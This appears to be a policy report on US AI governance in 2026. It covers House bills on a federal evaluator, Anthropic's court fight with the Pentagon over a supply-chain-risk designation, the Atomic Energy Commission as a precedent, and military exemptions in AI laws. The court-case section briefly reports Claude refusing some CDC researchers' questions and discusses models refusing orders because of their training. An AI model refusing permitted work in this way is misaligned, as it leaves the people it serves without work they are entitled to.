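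Democrats remained divided despite her support. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that she had already faced significant criticism over preemption. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a House Democratic commission on AI as saying that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the problem. Many Democrats don't want to replace working state laws with federal ones that may be weaker and would expire after three years.

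The White House has the opposite objection, having been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trump wants Congress to override state laws, but has preferred voluntary agreements between the federal government and developers. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backs the draft, argues that 50 different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

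Industry is divided. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House, partly because some companies opposed it. A company close to the threshold might reasonably fear that audits would cost it proportionally more than they would cost OpenAI or Google. Some investors oppose strict rules in general. In 2025, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules.

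Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so supporters of a federal evaluator will have to start again. Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. A bill that preempts state laws in return for light federal duties is therefore much less likely to advance, and Trahan and other Democrats will have more power to demand mandatory testing or preemption of fewer state laws.

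Democrats still cannot pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The most likely compromise would therefore give Trump some preemption of state laws and the Democrats stricter evaluation. Developers may also become more willing to compromise as their duties under state laws accumulate. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

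## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use

The plans for a federal evaluator deal with the companies that build frontier models, but they leave open what the government may do with a model it has bought. In 2025 the best-known limits on the US military's use of frontier AI were two clauses in Anthropic's terms of use, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove them.

### From contract to deadline

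US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

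Anthropic had already loosened its terms for military customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the model and had no technical means to stop a forbidden use.

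In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy. In his memorandum on AI strategy, which also contains the rule about deploying new models within 30 days, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the vendor's usage policy prohibits it.

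Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. The court describes the private talks as respectful throughout, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

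Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier's products from government and contractor systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February.

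At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, wrote in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that under the two posts, the National Endowment for the Arts would be unable to use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude would be unable to be a defence contractor.

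The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March and cited two different statutes. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

### OpenAI's replacement agreement

Within hours of Trump's post, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified government systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would uphold the same safety principles for which the government had just punished Anthropic.

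The extracts that OpenAI published from its agreement with the Pentagon allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. This gives little protection beyond existing rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

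OpenAI put more weight on technical arrangements. It would run the models in the cloud behind its own safety filters, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would stay involved. Amodei dismissed the filters as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If the filters work as OpenAI described, though, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, which could not interfere with its model after delivery, with a supplier that keeps some technical control.

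### One company under two statutes

Congress wrote both statutes to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computer systems. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the Pentagon's national-security systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to executive agencies generally. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that before 2026 the government had used § 4713 for only one order, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

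Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It brought its § 4713 challenge in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because such challenges go straight there, and its other claims in the district court in California. The outcomes differed, partly because the legal definitions involved are different.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
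| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld two to one, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin held that § 3252 is about covert acts by hostile parties. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not fit that description, and Lin wrote that asking awkward questions does not make a company a potential adversary.

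The government's evidence was also thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after the posts on social media. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that a model does not change after delivery, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government did not dispute this and dropped the claim. It also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic.

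Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to decide that less intrusive measures would not work, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees stated this conclusion without discussing any alternative. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier.

The D.C. Circuit interpreted a more broadly worded statute. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the supplier need not intend harm. According to Mondaq (2026), the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot change the model afterward. The court distinguished Judge Lin's ruling because the two statutes use different words,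 and did not say that she had misread § 3252.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the two incidents the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly objected to a military operation under its terms of use. The California record makes both look less serious. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor, and Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

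Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought that § 4713 requires the same malicious intent as § 3252, so the Pentagon had used it unlawfully. Anthropic had made a similar argument. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious tampering. The majority could answer that Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713 where the older § 3252 has "an adversary", and presumably intended the difference.

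The majority's reading is possible, but its limits are hard to identify. Every developer, including OpenAI, shapes its model's behaviour through training and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without protection. If the definition covers nearly every supplier, the main remaining limit is the defence secretary's judgement that excluding a particular one is necessary.

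### Punished for speaking or for refusing

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for criticising it, but the Pentagon may decline to deal with a company that rejects its terms. Anthropic had criticised the government and rejected the Pentagon's terms in the same week, so the courts had to decide which had caused the designation.

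Judge Lin thought the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of the company's criticism. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while officials praised its work. The record does not mention a supply-chain risk until after the press had reported on the talks. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The government also kept negotiating after the designation. In April it discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with advanced hacking abilities, which made little sense if officials suspected the company of sabotage.

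The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had acted against the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the speech and the government's action, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

Judge Lin was reviewing the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower determination under § 4713. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude. Judge Lin therefore has much the stronger argument on the broader measures. The narrower determination is a closer case, though the complaints about the press in Michael's memo make it difficult to read as purely contractual.

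Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation, and Judge Lin found no emergency that could justify this. The fear that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use had proved unfounded, and the Pentagon itself decides when to deploy a new one. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. It had already refused to suspend the designation in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to MeriTalk. In September it treated the missing procedure as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This standard is uncomfortable because it most easily excuses the lack of a hearing when an official has already made up his mind.

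### What contractors have to do

The posts of 27 February led the State and Treasury departments, among others, to begin cancelling or blocking Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and made her order permanent in August, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

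The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts under § 4713. This exclusion is much narrower than what Hegseth's post described. Mondaq advises that contractors need not remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that the ban then covers work on that contract. A shipbuilder might have to stop using Claude to draft technical manuals for the Navy, but its marketing department could probably keep using it. The shipbuilder would also have to make a reasonable inquiry into where its suppliers use Claude, which may be harder than removing it.

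The government has taken different positions on how far the exclusion goes. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that in the California case Justice Department lawyers said a contractor could still use Claude as a tool to write software for a military system. They were describing the § 3252 designation, which Judge Lin has since struck down. Steptoe notes that under § 4713 the Pentagon has suggested that contractors may not use excluded products on certain systems even outside contract work, which may exceed its authority. To apply the ban broadly, the Pentagon must post a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it had not done by mid-October. Cautious contractors may drop Claude anyway, because they could lose a contract over a mistake.

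Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, with all its active judges if necessary. The company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November, with no ruling on the petition. Such petitions rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California court's ruling improve this one's chances. If it fails, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order had been on hold in another appeals court until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Congress could also change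 the law, and *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill provision that would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a security risk for declining contract terms.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument starts from the fact that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces and appoints their leaders, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. Most supporters of democracy would accept the general principle. A country whose generals needed a company's approval for lawful operations would have a serious problem, however sensible the company was.

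The Pentagon also argues that Anthropic's limits could endanger soldiers' lives. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If missiles were approaching a ship, the crew might not have time for a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this kind of operational uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

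The safety argument confuses limits set by a contract with limits that come from a model's training. A contract clause cannot make a model stop working during a battle. A model might refuse an order because of its training, as the CDC's version of Claude did, but deleting the clause would not change the training. The remedy is to test the model thoroughly on military tasks before deployment, as the Pentagon already does, and to reject it if it refuses too often. Changing suppliers would not remove the danger either, since the government conceded in California that Claude carries no more technical risk than any other model whose workings are opaque.

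Anthropic agrees that the military, not private companies, should make military decisions. Amodei said the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select targets without human supervision, and its main point on surveillance was that the law had not caught up with AI. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it bought location data from commercial brokers, including data from Americans' phones, without warrants. Analysts can look up only a limited number of people in such data, but an AI system could build files on millions, and much of this might be lawful.

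Anthropic has a stronger case for limiting the use of its models in weapons than in surveillance. A manufacturer knows things about its product's failures that the buyer doesn't, and companies routinely warn that a product is unfit for some purpose. The limit on weapons should loosen as models improve. How much the state may watch its citizens is mostly a political question, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority to answer it. Anthropic was still free to refuse to help, just as a printer may turn down a legal job.

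In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that both sides were entitled to walk away. They say that the Pentagon can reasonably demand products that meet its needs, that Anthropic can decline to make them, and that leading models are similar enough for the Pentagon to find a replacement. They object only to the government's threats. Anthropic's lawyer made much the same point in court, saying that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Schneier and Sanders also call Amodei's stance mostly posturing, and note that Anthropic knew what working with the Pentagon would involve when it took the Pentagon's money.

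Parting ways would have been a fair end to the commercial dispute, but it would not have settled what the military may do with the next supplier's model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued a week before the deadline that Congress should decide this. He thought the threatened designation was extreme and probably illegal, but also that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. He suggested that readers who side with Anthropic against Trump imagine a different president in 2029 whose AI supplier, perhaps xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil-rights enforcement. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also wants Congress to set the rules. Schneier and Sanders take a similar position, concluding that if the public objects to AI surveillance or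 autonomous weapons, it needs new legal restrictions on them.

Rozenshtein proposes that Congress regulate both the military and the companies that sell to it. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and which features companies must build in or leave out. It could also require reports on how the military uses these systems. But Congress had passed no substantive limits of this kind when he wrote, and a president who dislikes such limits can veto them. A company can impose its terms at once, which is a good reason to tolerate them while Congress is deciding, but not to rely on them for long.

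### The limits of a contract

Anthropic's terms bound the Pentagon only when it used Anthropic's models. OpenAI had an agreement ready within hours, and Schneier and Sanders point out that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it can run without any company's permission. If OpenAI had also refused, the military would have had somewhat weaker models, but it could still have used them for surveillance. Antitrust law would also have made it risky for the frontier companies to agree to insist on the same two limits.

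The limits also lasted only as long as the business relationship. The Pentagon demanded their removal within months of signing the $200 million agreement. Even if Amodei had won the argument, a new chief executive could have dropped the limits to win a larger contract, or a new defence secretary could have changed suppliers. A statute can also be repealed, but that takes a vote of both chambers and usually the president's signature.

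The public had no part in writing the terms. Amodei and Michael discussed by email when a machine would be allowed to kill without human approval and how closely the government could watch Americans. The emails became public only because the dispute went to court and the government had to file its records. If the two men had agreed on 4 March, when they were "very close", the compromise might never have become public. OpenAI chose which parts of its own agreement to publish. Anthropic's open refusal did start a public argument, but the public cannot rely on companies being willing to lose contracts.

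Above all, the people whom the two limits protected could not enforce them. American courts rarely let outsiders sue over a government contract, even one meant to help them. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let Santa Clara County, California, sue drug companies for overcharging its public clinics in breach of their pricing agreements with the federal government. An American whom the military had watched with Claude would have faced the same obstacle, and would probably never have learned of the surveillance. Anthropic could have sued, but it could not see what the military was doing with the model either. Legislation can give people rights that a contract between other parties does not. The Privacy Act of 1974, for example, lets individuals sue federal agencies that mishandle their records, although agencies can exempt many intelligence files from it.

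## The Atomic Energy Commission, one civilian agency for military and civilian uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who may set limits on a technology that both soldiers and civilians use. The United States faced a similar question about atomic energy in 1946, and Congress put military and civilian uses under one civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an arrangement that lasted 28 years.

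### Generals and scientists

The US Army had run the secret wartime project that built the atomic bomb, under General Leslie Groves. In October 1945 the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have set up a part-time commission and allowed serving officers to sit on it. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb went to Washington to oppose the bill. They feared that permanent military secrecy would stifle research and that officers would neglect every use of atomic energy except weapons.

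The Department of Energy's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* calls Senator Brien McMahon the principal author of the eventual law. McMahon proposed a full-time commission of civilians. Then, in February 1946, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets, which strengthened the case for a military role. Senator Arthur Vandenberg brokered a compromise in which civilians would decide, but the armed forces would have a right to be heard. President Truman signed the law on 1 August.

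### What the 1946 Act put in public hands

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) gave the AEC five commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. After a transition they served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not hold another job, which kept serving military officers off the commission.

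The armed forces had a Military Liaison Committee instead. The AEC had to consult it about making, storing and using bombs, and keep it fully informed. The military could not veto the AEC's decisions, but if the committee thought one harmed the armed forces, it could complain to the secretary of war or of the navy, who could take the matter to the president.

The AEC owned all fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and nearly all the plants that could produce it. It could lend material to hospitals and researchers, but never enough for a bomb, and had to take it back from anyone who ignored the safety rules. It also took over the army's bombs and could make more only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. From the Eisenhower administration onward, however, the military held nearly all the weapons, though it still needed presidential authority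 to use one, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The Act also created a class of secrets called Restricted Data. It covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private researcher had discovered it, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. People who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

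Two less famous provisions are just as relevant to AI. Before the AEC licensed any practical civilian use, Congress had to receive a report on that use's likely social, political, economic and international effects, and then had 90 days to object by passing a law. The AEC also had to refuse or restrict any licence that might help create a monopoly. Neither provision had much effect at first, because the secrecy rules kept private companies out of the reactor business.

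### A committee with access to the secrets

Ordinary members of Congress could not supervise the AEC because they were not allowed to know about its work. The Act therefore created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could hire its own experts and compel witnesses to testify.

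The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy and could recommend legislation to both chambers, whereas most joint committees of Congress only study a subject. It also acquired a legislative veto, which let it block some executive branch decisions before they took effect. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

The committee's weakness was its enthusiasm for nuclear technology. It pressed for more nuclear weapons whichever party controlled it, and Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* credits it with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy. In 1956 two of its members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, wanted the AEC to build six pilot power plants itself because they thought private industry was moving too slowly.

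### Three jobs for one agency

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), an official history by the regulator's historian, the country had no urgent need for more electricity, and the government was more worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, had warned of a "nuclear power race" in 1953. Companies could now own reactors and see much of the technical data, but the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. The 1954 act kept the Joint Committee and the penalties for disclosing Restricted Data (U.S. Congress, 1954).

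The AEC now had to make weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from those reactors. It offered companies free research in its laboratories and free use of reactor fuel for seven years, and the same five commissioners decided whether those companies' reactors were safe enough. Walker calls the three roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". They were hard to separate because few people outside the AEC's programmes knew how reactors behaved. Commissioner Willard Libby showed their incompatibility in 1955 when he said that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation".

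### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it consumes. The site was on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

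The AEC's promotional programme badly needed a success. In June a congressman told the chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the utilities did not really intend to build the reactor. Although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit, Strauss replied that the utilities had already spent $8 million and that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August.

Murray disclosed the experts' doubts to Congress the next day. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and it offered the Joint Committee a copy only if the committee kept it confidential, a condition the committee rejected. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to grant a conditional permit. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily do so before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

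The majority could point out that the AEC's own staff was more optimistic than the outside experts, and that the companies still needed a second licence to operate the reactor. But an agency that has encouraged investors to build a reactor will find it hard to refuse them permission to run it. The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody and doesn't prove that the vote ten years earlier was wrong, but it makes the experts' caution look reasonable.

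The Joint Committee's staff considered whether to split the AEC, but concluded that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead wrote the expert panel into law, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three reforms but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to a bill it wanted, which would add $500 million of government accident insurance to the $60 million available from private insurers.

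### The split of 1974

The conflict outlasted these reforms. In late 1970 and early 1971, government researchers tested emergency cooling on a simulated reactor core, and about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The test core was nine inches long, one-sixteenth the length of a real one, so the result was hardly conclusive. But the AEC, which was seeking money for breeder reactors and under pressure to license plants faster, tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Walker thinks that its handling of the problem lent credibility to critics who said it put promotion before safety.

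President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Two agencies replaced the AEC on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of civilian nuclear power, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research and weapons. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

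The split had supporters besides the AEC's critics. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) lists Holifield, who had been pressing for more reactors since the 1950s, as the bill's sponsor. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy, and such an agency could hardly also license one of them. NRC (2014) credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", though the NRC is not a neutral judge, since the separation created it.

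Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees.

| | 1946–1954 | 1954–1974 | Since 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes nuclear weapons | AEC | AEC | Department of Energy |
| Promotes civilian reactors | AEC, through research | AEC | Department of Energy |
| Licenses civilian reactors | No commercial reactors | AEC | NRC |
| Oversees the work in Congress | Joint Committee | Joint Committee | Several committees in each chamber |

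The reform left the weapons programme largely in charge of its own safety. The NRC does not license nuclear weapons or the plants that make them. The Department of Energy runs those plants and sets most of their safety rules. The armed forces look after the weapons in their custody, and a joint programme of the Navy and the department supervises the reactors on warships. In 1988, after safety problems at ageing weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its experts examine the plants and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary can reject.

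### What an AI agency could borrow

The Military Liaison Committee is a good model for AI because it gave the armed forces a hearing without putting them in charge. The executive order of June 2026 instead lets the director of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, decide which models qualify for early government testing. Under an arrangement like that of 1946, a civilian evaluator would make that decision and the Pentagon could appeal to the president. A commission of several members would also be better than a single director because members could dissent, as Murray did under Strauss.

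A joint committee for AI could solve part of the secrecy problem. Its members and staff would be cleared to read classified tests of frontier models and the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, including terms like those Amodei and Michael discussed by email. It could not have the old legislative veto, but Congress can still require an agency to report a decision and wait before acting on it, as the 1946 Act did. Limited terms might keep members from becoming as attached to the technology as Holifield was. The committee would also need protection for whistleblowers, because the AEC did not volunteer its experts' doubts in 1956.

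The case for separating regulation from promotion is strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business, and moving it out would reduce the conflict between the two roles. But the objection from 1957 applies again, because a new agency would compete for the same few experts. Reforms like those of 1957 would be quicker. Before creating a new agency, Congress could give CAISI an outside expert panel and require it to publish the panel's advice, removing only the dangerous details.

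Separation also doesn't protect a regulator from the president. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to adopt deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

### Where the comparison fails

In 1946 the government could easily take ownership of atomic energy because it had already paid for the plants and the bombs. Private investors paid for frontier AI, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, so nationalising the industry would be enormously expensive.

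The AEC could also count and recall its uranium, but nobody can recall copies of a model's weights. Secrecy would not easily substitute for that control, because if Congress made AI research secret from the moment of discovery, the rule would cover much of what university computer scientists publish. Even with nuclear weapons, the government failed in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped its lawsuit after similar information appeared elsewhere.

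AI is also used in far more places than atomic energy was. By 1962 the United States had fourteen power reactors in operation or under construction, and the AEC could judge each one separately. No agency could do that for every hospital, bank and school that uses AI. Reviewing the models themselves is more realistic, because few companies develop them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the nuclear approach applies to AI given these differences. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend the comparison and argue that governments should track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material. Chips are a closer equivalent to fissile material than model weights are, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity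 and the internet. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about existing models, because many of those with published weights run on modest hardware. Hendrycks and his co-authors are more convincing about the next frontier model, which will still need a great many chips to train. Controlling chips would therefore delay the spread of a new capability more than prevent it, and the delay would shorten as training methods improved.

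## Laws that exempt military AI, and ways to cover both uses

Congress put military and civilian atomic energy under one commission. By contrast, recent AI rules mostly contain a national-security exclusion, a clause that exempts military, defence or intelligence uses. A hospital that buys a frontier model may then have to follow rules that don't apply to an air force buying the same model. The air force has its own rules, but in the United States most of them are orders that the executive branch has given itself and can withdraw.

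### Three exclusions

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The exemption covers AI systems, the Act's term for finished products, and does not mention the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells a model to the public must therefore still test it and report incidents, even if a defence ministry is among its customers. A version built only for the military would probably be exempt from these requirements.

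The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. It is slightly stricter on national security, where a state need not apply the treaty but must still respect human-rights law and its own democratic institutions. However, a security programme that a state exempts is not subject to the oversight the treaty requires for other uses.

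In the United States, the main rules for civilian agencies are two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under M-25-21, an agency must test a "high-impact" system before using it, monitor it afterward, and give people a way to appeal. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights or health, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. M-25-22 covers purchasing and, for example, bars vendors from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

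Neither White House memorandum applies to national security systems. A statute defines these by function, and they include systems used for intelligence work, for commanding forces, or as part of a weapon, but not those used for routine business. The memoranda therefore cover the Pentagon's payroll software but not its targeting software.

### Why legislators leave the military out

The EU exempts military AI partly for constitutional reasons. Its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and Recital 24 of the AI Act cites that provision. The recital also describes international law as the better framework for regulating lethal force. This reasoning makes some sense because the AI Act is largely a product-safety law, and rules meant to keep products from hurting people are poorly suited to weapons designed to do so.

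Congress wrote the American exclusion's list of exempt functions in 1981, before modern AI, so that the Pentagon could buy computers for weapons and intelligence without following general purchasing rules that the military considered too slow.

Secrecy is another reason to exempt military AI. The AI Act requires providers to register many high-risk systems in a public database, and an enemy could learn from an entry what an army's software looks for. Officers also worry that a crew under attack could not wait for a system to be certified.

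These reasons justify only much narrower exclusions. Secrecy justifies limiting who reads a test report, but not skipping the test. Operational need is a strong argument for exempting the crew, but a weak one for exempting an intelligence agency that takes a year to build a database. The treaty limits what the EU can do, but each member state can still pass its own law on military AI.

The treaty argument is also weaker than it appears in the recital. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion goes against earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that EU privacy law still applied to telephone companies when a state ordered them to hand over customers' data for national security. The AI Act exempts private companies in a similar position, so a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

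### When a system changes sides

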